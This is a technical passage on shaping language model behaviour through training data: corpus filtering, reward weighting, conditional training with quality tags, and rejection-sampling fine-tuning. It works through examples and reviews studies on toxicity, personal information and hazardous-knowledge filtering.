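A model that matched the whole corpus exactly would predict accepted text nearly as well as one that matched the filtered corpus exactly. If the filter keeps a fraction A of documents, the first model gives each accepted document A times the probability that the second does, so their log-probabilities differ by −log A for the whole document. For a filter that keeps 2.1% of documents, the difference is 3.9 nats, or about 0.004 nats per token in a thousand-token document. Larger gaps between real models must come from limits on model size, training time or data.

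Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the effect of relaxing those limits. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens kept | −log of the share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 0.69 |
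| Repetition | Documents with few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 0.79 |
| English | Documents that a classifier labels as English | 28.2% | 1.27 |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 2.04 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier | 2.1% | 3.86 |

They trained models of 15 million, 80 million, 330 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text for as many passes as helped, and measured the average loss on three other text collections. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to match those trained on the four more loosely filtered versions. From 330 million parameters up, training on the unfiltered text gave a lower loss than training on any of the five filtered versions, if it ran long enough. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered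 text had the lowest loss, 3.37 nats per token. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

Repetition could explain part of this. DCLM-Baseline left about 14 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens would go over them almost 800 times. With a fixed set of documents, the lowest training loss comes from memorising them, and the identity with the conditioned corpus no longer holds. GPT-2 also memorised the 4,100 texts containing "amazing". The researchers therefore also trained on 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, which is more than RefinedWeb had left. The unfiltered text still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

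Unfiltered text needs more passes to overtake filtered text as the collection grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from these results to the 240 trillion tokens of a full Common Crawl collection and estimate that training without a filter would become best at around 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less.

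The extrapolation goes from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many. Two versions of the estimate, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the collection, both give 10³⁰ FLOP. Since compute is about six times parameters times tokens, this means a model with about 17 trillion parameters under the first assumption and about 170 trillion under the second. Both are far larger than the largest model in the experiments, which had 7 billion, so the figure is better evidence that filtering still helps at today's scale than of when it will stop helping.

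Their condition for when filtering helps is the share formula again, with right and wrong answers in the place of topics. They assume that a large model answers a question by a vote among similar training examples. Let q be the weighted share of those examples with the right answer, a_right the rate at which right examples pass the filter and a_wrong the rate for wrong ones. Filtering raises the log-probability of the right answer by

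−log(q + (1 − q) · a_wrong/a_right).

The gain is positive exactly when wrong examples pass the filter less often than right ones. If q is 0.3 and wrong examples pass half as often, the gain is 0.43 nats. If q is 0.9, the same filter gives a gain of only 0.05 nats. A very strict filter can do harm by removing nearly all the right examples, which drives a_right towards zero.

One estimate of q comes from a search of Common Crawl for documents related to questions in four school and university subjects. A language model judged whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer, and supporting documents were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones. In medical genetics, the subject with the most contradictions, the averages per question were 2.80 and 0.23, which puts q at about 0.92. At that value, even a filter that removed every wrong document would gain only 0.08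 nats. The estimate is rough because the counts weight all documents equally, while the formula weights them by similarity.

The experiments measured how well models predict fairly clean text and did not measure safety. A model that fits the whole web more closely also fits its insults and private details more closely, so a small improvement in loss isn't enough to decide whether to filter out such content.

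### Documents that slip through

A filter conditions on its own score, which only approximates the property the developer cares about. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If it caught 98% of hazardous documents across a whole corpus and let about 92% of all documents through, the hazardous share would fall to 2/92, or about 1/46, of its former size.

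That may remove less than it seems to. Suppose the missed 2% are a random sample of the hazardous documents. A model that matched the filtered corpus exactly would raise the subject 46 times less often, but given a prompt on the subject, it would continue just as a model matching the unfiltered corpus would. The filter can make a model ignorant of the subject only by leaving too few examples to learn from, so the number left matters as well as their share. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a subject that makes up 0.1% of the text accounts for 10 billion tokens, and missing 2% of them leaves 200 million.

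Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in small models of 64 million parameters. They trained the models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, deliberately leaving some of it unlabelled. The filtered model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories remained. Their alternative trains on everything but lets stories labelled as Spanish change only a reserved part of the network, which they delete afterwards. It kept the loss on Spanish higher than filtering did at every non-zero error rate they tried, but its English was somewhat worse.

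Filtering has so far become more effective as models grow, although larger models might be expected to learn more from the text a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated how many times less compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss on medical text. This factor grew with model size, and for the largest models it was about 30 when the filter removed whole documents. They warn that the trend could reverse in models large enough to learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples.

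Even a small rise in the labels' error rate, produced by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random, still made the filter much weaker. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, which catches more medical text but also discards more harmless text. Large models could then learn most of what they needed from the harmless text that remained, but the most aggressive filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, worsened performance everywhere.

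### Documents that are partly acceptable

Filtering by document keeps or removes each document as a whole, but many documents contain both acceptable and unacceptable text. GPT-2's training set was meant to be English, but some documents contained short French phrases, and the model picked up basic French from them. A document filter strict enough to catch such phrases would remove a lot of good English.

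Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. In one version the model still reads a medical token as context but doesn't train to predict it, and in the other a placeholder replaces the token. The second version gave a compute factor of over 7,000 for the largest models, against 30 for document filtering. The difference can't be due to a better classifier, since the document classifier scored 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the token classifier scored 0.89, each on its own test. At equal loss on medical text, token filtering also did less damage than document filtering to performance on the neighbouring subject of biology.

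Token filtering and document filtering train a model towards different distributions. When a token filter only skips predictions of unacceptable tokens, the model fits the corpus's next-token probabilities at each position, conditioned on that one token being acceptable. Conditioning whole texts also takes into account whether the rest of the text is likely to be acceptable. A token-filtered model can therefore begin a sentence that leads towards medicine, whereas a model that matched a perfectly filtered corpus would avoid it. Low-temperature sampling differs from the power distribution for the same reason, since it rescales probabilities at every step instead of once over whole texts.

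### What a filtered model can still do

For a prompt that no accepted document contains, the conditioned corpus defines no next-token probabilities, because both the prompt and its continuations have probability zero. The model's behaviour there depends on how it generalises. Rathi and Radford's models, trained on filtered text, still used medical words when asked medical questions, but almost always wrongly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models scored near chance on two medical examinations.

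*Deep Ignorance* is the largest of these experiments. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and the blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on tests of the hazardous subjects, scoring at chance in one test format, with no loss on general benchmarks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

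When the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, however, the filtered models answered well. A model trained without certain facts can still use them when it reads them, which matters if it can search the web. The test questions were mostly multiple-choice and covered only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the results do not show how well filtering would limit practical skill.

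Filtering out toxic text has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which models trained on filtered text and then taught to behave safely were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered models given the same safety training. They suspect that filtering works better on precise facts because each appears in a small number of documents, and a model trained without those documents can't reconstruct the fact. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, so they think a model can acquire it from text that passes the filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

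To test whether filtered models can still learn to refuse, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token filtering to how easily a model can tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text lacks this cue because its words also appear in harmless text. But filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removes both subjects can't easily train the model to treat them differently.

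## Reward weighting and control tokens on a fixed corpus

A filter gives every document a weight of 1 or 0. Developers can also use the scores without discarding any text. In reward weighting, a document's score determines how much it counts in training. In conditional training, each piece of text carries a tag that marks it as good or bad, and the developer uses the good tag to request good text when generating.

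### Weighting documents by reward

Reward weighting multiplies each document's log-probability in maximum likelihood training by exp(r(x)/β). For documents from the corpus distribution p, the objective to maximise is then

Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · log π(x).

The corpus tilt is q(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, so this objective equals Z · Σ q(x) · log π(x), where the sum is the average log-probability the model assigns to text from q. As with filtered text, that average differs from −KL(q||π) only by the entropy of q, which does not depend on the model. Maximising the weighted log-likelihood therefore minimises the forward KL to the corpus tilt, and the developer doesn't need to compute Z.

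In a corpus of 100 documents with the four example texts in their usual proportions, the 10 copies of D have 29.6% of the total weight at β = 1, the same as D's probability under the target.

The method comes from robotics, where Peters and Schaal (2007) used it to learn control from immediate rewards in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) applied exponentiated rewards to tasks that have a reference output, with the reward measuring closeness to that reference, and derived the link to KL divergence. Its target is proportional to exp(r(x)/β) alone, which is the tilt of a uniform starting distribution. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) points out that an input with two reference outputs then has two targets, so it is unclear what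 the trained model converges to. A corpus tilt avoids this problem because it has one starting distribution and one reward.

### Effective sample size

A weighted corpus has the right proportions on average, but a few documents may have most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted documents would be as informative as the weighted ones. For n documents with weights w, it is (Σw)² / Σw², which equals n if all weights are equal and 1 if one document has all the weight.

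Squaring the weight exp(r/β) gives exp(2r/β), the weight at half the temperature. In a large sample, the effective share of the documents is therefore Z² at β divided by Z at β/2. For the four texts at β = 1, this is 2.498² / 9.554, or 65%. At β = 0.5 it is 9.554² / 325.8, or 28%, so a thousand documents count as about 280. As β approaches zero, the share falls to 10%, the proportion of D in the corpus.

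For a hard filter, the effective share is the acceptance rate. The filter that removes A has an effective share of 60%, close to the 62% for the tilt with the same mean reward. The share can be much lower when rewards are continuous. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the share is exp(−σ²/β²), which is 37% when β equals σ and 1.8% when β is half of σ. At 1.8%, the developer trains on the whole corpus but gets updates as noisy as those from a fiftieth of it, and a large model may memorise the few documents that have most of the weight.

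### Weighting sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, weight segments instead of documents. A segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code, and its weight is exp(R/β), where R is the segment's own reward. Each segment's log-probability, given the earlier text, enters the objective with that weight. For any given earlier text, the best model then satisfies

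π(segment | earlier text) ∝ p(segment | earlier text) · exp(R(segment)/β).

Tilting whole documents by the sum of their segments' rewards would also multiply each segment's probability by the average multiplier over its possible continuations. Segment weighting omits this factor, so it doesn't lower the probability of a sentence that tends to lead to bad sentences if the sentence's own score is acceptable.

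In an example corpus of two-sentence documents, half open calmly and half angrily. The second sentence is an insult in 10% of the calm documents and 60% of the angry ones. An insult has a reward of −1 and every other sentence has a reward of 0. At β = 0.5, the odds of an insult fall by a factor of 7.4.

| | Corpus | Sentence weighting | Document weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry opening | 50% | 50% | 34.5% |
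| Insult after a calm opening | 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Insult after an angry opening | 60% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Insults overall | 35% | 9.2% | 6.8% |

After a given opening, the two methods agree. Document weighting also makes angry openings rarer, because they often lead to insults.

Sentence weighting wastes less data than document weighting. A document's weight is the product of its sentences' weights, so if the sentences' rewards are independent, their effective shares multiply too. With 50 sentences and an effective share of 95% for each, the effective share for whole documents is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Sentence weighting keeps the share at 95%, but its target doesn't take into account what comes after each sentence.

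### Subtracting an expected reward

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) replaces the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward in that situation. In the version that Korbak and colleagues use, an extra output of the language model produces an estimate V, at every token, of the reward of the sentence in progress, and the weight is exp((R − V)/β). Training improves the language model and the estimate together.

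Subtracting V does not change the ideal model as long as V depends only on the text before the token being predicted, because it then divides the weights of all possible next tokens by the same factor and leaves their odds the same. If V also took the token into account, it would cancel part of the weight that the token should get. Subtracting V does change how much each context counts in training. In the two-sentence example, reward weighting gives the second sentence an average weight of 0.91 after a calm opening and 0.48 after an angry one, so the model learns less about how to continue angry text. Subtracting the expected rewards of −0.1 and −0.6 raises the averages to 1.12 and 1.60, so the model gets more practice with angry text, which it needs if it has to respond well to hostile prompts.

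In robotics, advantage weighting also accounts for later consequences, because the advantage depends on the expected return, the reward from an action and everything after it (*Q-Value Weighted Regression*, 2021). Korbak and colleagues train V to predict only the current sentence's reward, so their version still treats an angry opening as harmless.

### Conditional training

In conditional training, the developer puts a "good" tag before each segment whose reward reaches a threshold and a "bad" tag before every other segment, then trains the model on the tagged text with the ordinary objective. The log-probability of a tagged document splits into two parts, one for predicting the tags and one for predicting the text given the tags. The second part trains the model on two distributions, p(segment | earlier text, good) and p(segment | earlier text, bad). To generate text, the developer prompts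 the model with the good tag. In his thesis, Korbak describes conditional training as imitating internet text conditioned on alignment scores.

With unlimited data, the good distribution is the one a model would learn if it trained only to predict good segments, with all earlier text still available as context. Filtering by segment and conditional training therefore have the same target. However, a filter discards the bad text along with the grammar, facts and vocabulary in it. Conditional training uses all of the text to train one network, so what the model learns from the bad segments can also improve its predictions of the good ones.

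The tag also specifies the kind of text to produce, which an untagged model has to infer from the context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the untagged model's next-token probability as an average over possible kinds of text, weighted by how likely each kind is given the context. A few rude sentences in a prompt make the rude kind more likely, so the model continues in that style. If a tag sets the kind of text instead, the person who writes the prompt no longer controls it.

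Like sentence weighting, sentence-level tags don't account for the sentences that follow. In the two-sentence example, a model conditioned on good tags for both sentences never produces an insult, but it still opens angrily half the time. Filtering whole documents would reduce angry openings to 31%.

With more than two tags, conditional training can also reproduce a tilt with a finite temperature. Suppose the four texts carry tags for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with corpus shares of 40%, 50% and 10%. Tilting these shares at β = 1 gives 16.0%, 54.4% and 29.6%. If the developer draws a tag with these probabilities and then generates a text with that tag, the result is exactly the corpus tilt, since each tag covers a single reward. To change β, the developer only has to change the tag probabilities, whereas reward weighting needs a new training run. The model still learns what the rarest tag means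 from only a tenth of the corpus, which may be too little data.

### The 2023 comparison

Korbak and colleagues trained models from scratch with ordinary maximum likelihood and with five objectives that use feedback: document filtering, conditional training, reward weighting, advantage weighting and unlikelihood training. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Unlikelihood training trains normally on good segments and lowers the probability of each token in bad ones. Its optimum is generally not a tilt of the corpus.

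The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Toxicity:** The reward was minus the probability of toxicity that a classifier gave to each sentence.
- **Personal information:** The reward was minus the number of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items that a detector found, per character.
- **Python style:** The reward was minus the number of violations of PEP8, the official Python style guide, per character, for each line of code.

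For the first two tasks, the researchers took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text. For the third, they used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

The misalignment score is minus the average reward of 4,096 texts that a model generates without a prompt. Capability is harder to measure in one number, and the researchers used the forward KL from GPT-3 to the trained model, estimated from 4,096 GPT-3 texts. For the Python task, they replaced GPT-3 with a 12-billion-parameter Codex model, which was trained for code. They note that this measure favours models trained like GPT-3, without constraints. Neither this nor any other measurement in the paper shows how close a model came to its own tilted corpus.

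On toxicity, the maximum-likelihood model had a misalignment score of 0.0141 and the conditional model 0.0011, a reduction by a factor of 13. The conditional model was the best of the feedback objectives on both measures for this task. It was also the only one never beaten on both measures at once by another feedback objective on any of the three tasks. Filtering had the best score on Python style and was competitive on the other tasks, but it lost the most capability on personal information and Python style. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot and the other two problems only slightly. Reward weighting and advantage weighting improved the scores only slightly and reduced capability significantly.

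The two successful objectives, conditional training and to some extent filtering, also reduced diversity, which the researchers measured by the entropy of the words across 2,048 generated texts. Both kept repetition, measured by the share of distinct words within a text, close to that of the maximum-likelihood model. The other three objectives preserved the entropy but produced slightly more repetition. A model that matches a conditioned corpus should have lower entropy, since such a corpus covers less than the original. None of the objectives caused a collapse like the one in the GPT-2 experiments that maximised reward.

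The researchers tested the models against hostile prompts written by InstructGPT, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT saw four earlier prompts, with successful ones more likely to be chosen, and wrote 20 new ones. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall. After ten rounds on toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's score was up to ten times lower than the maximum-likelihood model's. The unlikelihood model was the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. Every model's score was still rising after ten rounds, so more rounds would probably have made the attacks more successful against all of them.

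### Feedback from the start or at the end

The paper also compares conditional pretraining with adding feedback late in training. The researchers took maximum-likelihood models that had trained on half or nine tenths of the data and finetuned them with feedback on the rest. The paper gives the shorter finetuning run as 330 million tokens in some places, 300 million in others, and 3.3 billion once. The whole pretraining run was 3.32 billion tokens, and a tenth of that is 332 million, so 330 million is very likely correct.

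On personal information, conditional pretraining reached a misalignment score of 0.0013. The best finetuned models reached 0.0018 after about 1.6 billion tokens with feedback and 0.0023 after about 330 million. Korbak and colleagues say that pretraining with feedback was two to three times as effective as the shorter finetuning run, but 0.0023 is only about 1.8 times 0.0013. The gap was larger under attack, where the pretrained model took ten rounds to reach the score that a finetuned model had after one.

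Some of this gap may come from how the tags were introduced. Finetuning with tags adds two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary, and the researchers saw a clear drop in alignment and capability over the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run. They also left reinforcement learning with a KL penalty out of the paper because their results with it were not competitive with supervised finetuning. The comparison therefore covers early and late supervised training on small models, and it does not show how early feedback compares with well-tuned reinforcement learning.

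### Why reward weighting did poorly

The temperatures in the paper's appendix make the weights nearly uniform. For toxicity, β is 1 and the reward lies between −1 and 0, so the weights range from 0.37 for the most toxic sentence to 1 for the cleanest. For any given earlier text, a model that matched this target perfectly would keep more than a third of the next sentence's average toxicity. The conditional model reduced toxicity by 92%. Its threshold was much stricter, listed in the appendix as 0.00056, which is apparently the highest probability of toxicity at which a sentence still counted as good.

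For the other two tasks, the weights had almost no effect. In the personal information task, a 100-character sentence containing two names has a reward of −0.02. With the β = 10 listed for reward weighting, its weight is 0.998. If the researchers used the rewards as they define them, reward weighting was nearly the same as ordinary training on this task, so it is not surprising that the score hardly changed. Advantage weighting used β = 0.1, which gives the same sentence a weight of about 0.82 relative to a sentence without personal information in the same context.

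The weights can't explain the loss of capability either. When the largest weight is e times the smallest, the effective sample size is at least 79% of the sample, and the figure for toxicity must have been higher because most sentences in the corpus are not toxic. A more likely cause is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Korbak and colleagues tuned it separately for each objective. On toxicity, both weighted objectives used a batch size of 1,024, while the others used 64. For the same number of tokens, batches 16 times as large give a sixteenth of the updates.

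The researchers also finetuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives the pretraining batch size and average GLUE score for each objective.

| Objective | Toxicity: batch size | Toxicity: GLUE | Personal information: batch size | Personal information: GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 64 | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
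| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Advantage weighting | 1,024 | 66.0 | 64 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | 1,024 | 58.2 | 64 | 70.1 |

An untrained network finetuned on the tests alone scored 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model had learned little in pretraining that helped on those tests. With a batch size of 64, the two weighted objectives scored within about two points of maximum likelihood. Two tasks aren't enough to prove that the batch size was responsible, but it explains the pattern better than a general weakness of weighting does.

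A lower temperature β might have given better scores, but the researchers chose β using both the misalignment score and the KL from GPT-3, so they may have rejected lower values because capability suffered. A lower β also gives good sentences no extra weight relative to one another when most have rewards near 0. It mainly removes bad sentences, as a filter does. For a reward such as toxicity, where most text is acceptable, lowering β makes the tilt similar to a filter long before the weights become noisy.

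In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) compare weighting with its alternatives under more even conditions. They trained three models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, using 5,000 human demonstrations of uneven quality, and matched the data and the amount of training within each model. Weighting a demonstration step by min(exp(10Δ), 2), where Δ is the progress the robot makes in that step, is the same as a tilt with β = 0.1 and a ceiling on the reward. The ceiling limits the noise from large weights, but it gives all steps above it the same weight.

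The ranking depended on the model. For one model, weighting and conditioning on quality tags gave similar average success rates, both higher than filtering. Conditioning was best for the second model, and filtering and weighting were best for the third. The models are robot policies that the researchers then finetuned on new tasks, so the result doesn't transfer directly to text, but it shows that weighting can match conditioning when both have a fair setup.

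### Tagging at larger scale

Later work has tested tags on models up to about 100 times as large as those in the 2023 comparison, mostly to improve capability. Korbak and colleagues mention one early exception, Google's PaLM 2 (2023), whose developers tagged only a fraction of the pretraining data and got good results on toxicity.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens with these tags had the same average score on ten benchmarks as a model trained without them on 240 billion. After replacing the domains with meaningless codes, the researchers concluded that the tags work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A tag can therefore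 be useful without containing any judgement of quality.

A later study repeated the 2023 toxicity test with the same classifier and sampling settings. Starting the text with the Wikipedia domain made the tagged model's toxicity several-fold lower than that of a standard model generating without the domain. It also lowered the standard model's toxicity, though by less, so models can pick up some of this control from web text that happens to contain addresses, without any tagging by the developer.

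A model trained only on tagged text depends on the tags. When Gao and colleagues tagged all of the training data and then tested without tags, accuracy on difficult science questions dropped from 42.7% to 28.8%. They solved this by training on untagged text for the last 10% of the run. Korbak and colleagues had left 1% of sentences untagged for a similar reason.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reward-based tags. A language model grades each document on its writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and the training text starts with one of five labels from "low" to "high". A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with labels on its mathematics and code averaged 48.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model without labels. Labelling only these documents, about 15% of the data, worked as well on average as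 labelling everything. In a related experiment, replacing the label with a written critique raised the average from 53.1 to 55.7.

The gains were less consistent on stronger models. Cui and colleagues continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. The tagged version scored 70.0 on the coding benchmark HumanEval, 10.3 points above the untagged one, but on MBPP, another coding benchmark, it scored 55.3 against the untagged version's 60.0. On school mathematics problems, both versions did worse than the model they started from, which got 92.1% correct, but the tagged version dropped less, to 87.5% against 78.3% for the untagged one. Gains were also small in supervised finetuning. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the data already being well curated, and a tag contains little information if nearly every document is good.

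Castillo and colleagues formalize this point. A tag can lower a model's loss by at most the information it adds to the context. A two-way tag can add at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, per segment, and adds nothing when the earlier text already reveals whether the next segment is good. To make the model rely on its tags, they spliced documents together so that the context predicted less. They also replaced two tags with 844 features, such as topics and styles, extracted automatically from the activity of another language model. A separate part of the network reads the features, and the text cannot change them.

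They trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way and had attackers add text to prompts to remove a feature the researchers had requested. After one automated attack, the model kept 92% of its score for expressing the requested feature, whereas a stronger ordinary model that received the request in its prompt kept 26%. A second attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, defeated 2 of 37 requests against the new model and 21 of 47 against a model of similar size that had learned to follow such requests only in finetuning. This agrees with the 2023 finding that early feedback is harder to undo, but the new model also has a different architecture, so the timing alone may not explain the result. An attacker who can change the model's internal values directly can still remove most of the control.

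The model mostly scored a little lower than the comparison model, for example 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the same data almost ten times, which they did to reduce the amount of labelling. Labelling at this level of detail took 5 to 10% of the compute, and labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining itself.

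## Tilting the corpus versus tilting the model's own samples

Filtering, weighting and tagging a corpus all start from existing text, most of it written by people. Developers can also sample text from the base model, score the samples with a reward and train on the good ones. The corpus tilt multiplies the corpus distribution p(x) by exp(r(x)/β), and the tilted target applies the same factor to the base model's distribution π0(x).

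### When the two targets agree

With finite rewards, the two targets are equal only if the model fits the corpus perfectly (π0 = p). With a hard filter, the model only has to give accepted texts the same relative probabilities as the corpus does, and its probabilities for rejected texts can be wrong.

Otherwise the tilted target inherits the model's errors. A tilt multiplies the odds between two texts by the same factor whether it is applied to the corpus or to the model, so if the model's odds for D against B are a fifth of the correct odds before the tilt, they are still a fifth of the correct odds after it. Suppose the corpus contains the four example texts in their usual proportions, but a model trained on it writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.45, 0.32, 0.21 and 0.02. At β = 1, D has probability 29.6% under the tilted corpus but only 7.2% under the tilted model. The forward KL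 from the corpus distribution to the model distribution is 0.085 nats before the tilt and 0.222 after it, because the tilt puts more weight on the text that the model gets most wrong. If the model's errors were mostly on low-reward texts, tilting would shrink the gap instead.

Some researchers deliberately start from the model rather than the corpus. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a verifier as a hard filter on the base model's answers. The correct answers keep their relative proportions, so the target contains every correct solution that the base model can produce. They cite findings that base models, when sampled enough times, already produce the solutions that reinforcement learning seems to teach them.

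### Rare texts and the cost of sampling

A language model gives almost every text some probability, so in principle the tilted target includes any good text in the corpus. But a text affects training only if the model samples it. A corpus may contain a proof of a kind that the model would write once in a billion attempts. Scoring the corpus finds it in one pass, while sampling takes a billion attempts on average to produce a similar one.

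The expected number of attempts is one over the acceptance rate, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 10,000 samples per accepted text. Khalifa and colleagues took about 48 hours to draw a million short texts from GPT-2. At that speed, 10,000 samples take about 29 minutes. A developer who filters a corpus at the same acceptance rate also has to score about 10,000 documents for each one kept, but doesn't have to generate them.

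The number of attempts can also be used to estimate how far the filter moves the model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that if the first accepted text is the M-th sample, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the base model. A developer can therefore estimate the divergence without knowing the acceptance rate. At an acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, the divergence is 9.2 nats.

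Sampling from the model can keep producing new accepted texts, whereas reweighting a corpus adds no documents. If the corpus has only 100 acceptable documents on a subject, a large model may memorise them. Sampling can also produce responses to prompts that no document in the corpus contains.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model trains on its own accepted samples. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applied this method to LLaMA models, generating up to 100 solutions to each problem and adding the correct ones to the training data. Kruszewski and colleagues show that training on such samples minimises the forward KL from the base model's filtered distribution. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the distributional policy gradient with a fixed proposal.

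In the LLaMA experiments, the researchers also removed near-duplicates, keeping one solution for each distinct list of equations. A method the model used 50 times then counts as much as one it used once, so rare methods have more weight in the training set than in the filtered distribution. Accuracy was similar with and without this step. The researchers concluded that the gains depend on the number of distinct correct solutions, not the total number of samples.

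If a developer draws the same number of samples for every problem and trains on all the accepted ones, easy problems get more weight. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies 90 times as many examples as one that it solves 1% of the time. The objective is then the sum of the problems' forward KLs, each weighted by that problem's acceptance rate. With 100 samples, a problem with an acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of supplying any examples.

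The filter also discards every wrong attempt. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) studied these attempts with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found that harder problems produce a wider variety of mistakes. The filtered target gives all wrong attempts zero probability, although a developer might use them to teach the model where its reasoning fails.

Gains can vary by several points between runs. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), one run of rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 60.1% on easy and medium problems, and a variant with a targeted mixture of samples reached 42.9% on hard ones. Both were large improvements over the baseline, but a different random seed gave 55.7% and 37.0%. A single run is therefore weak evidence for a difference of a few points between two versions of the method.

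### Repeating the tilt

Developers often repeat the procedure by sampling from the newly trained model, scoring the samples and training again. If each round uses soft weighting and the model fits its target exactly, the first round gives π1(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β). The second round multiplies π1 by the same factor, giving π2(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(2r(x)/β). After T rounds the exponent is T · r(x)/β, the same as after one round at temperature β/T. For example, two rounds at β = 1 raise D's probability from 10% to 57.1%, as does one round at β = 0.5. Even with a mild temperature in each round, the final model can therefore move far from the base model unless the developer also limits the number of rounds.

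Reweighting a fixed corpus doesn't build up this way, because the corpus stays the same whichever model trains on it. A developer who wants a stronger tilt has to lower β directly.

In *Discrete Tilt Matching*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tilt the model in repeated small steps. They note that weighting samples from the base model in one large step usually fails because the weights vary too much. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, one step at β = σ/2 has an effective sample size of 1.8% of the samples. Four steps at β = 2σ reach the same target, and each has an effective sample size of 78%. But this requires four rounds of sampling and training, and errors from one round carry over to the next. They applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right.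 They report strong gains on Sudoku and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and competitive results on two mathematics benchmarks.

A fixed hard filter changes nothing after the first round if the model fits its target exactly, because the model then produces only accepted texts. Real models don't fit exactly. After GPT-2 was trained on texts containing "amazing", only 56% of its samples contained the word, so a second round would still have texts to remove. But the second round would start from the fitted model and keep any distortion the first round introduced among the accepted texts.

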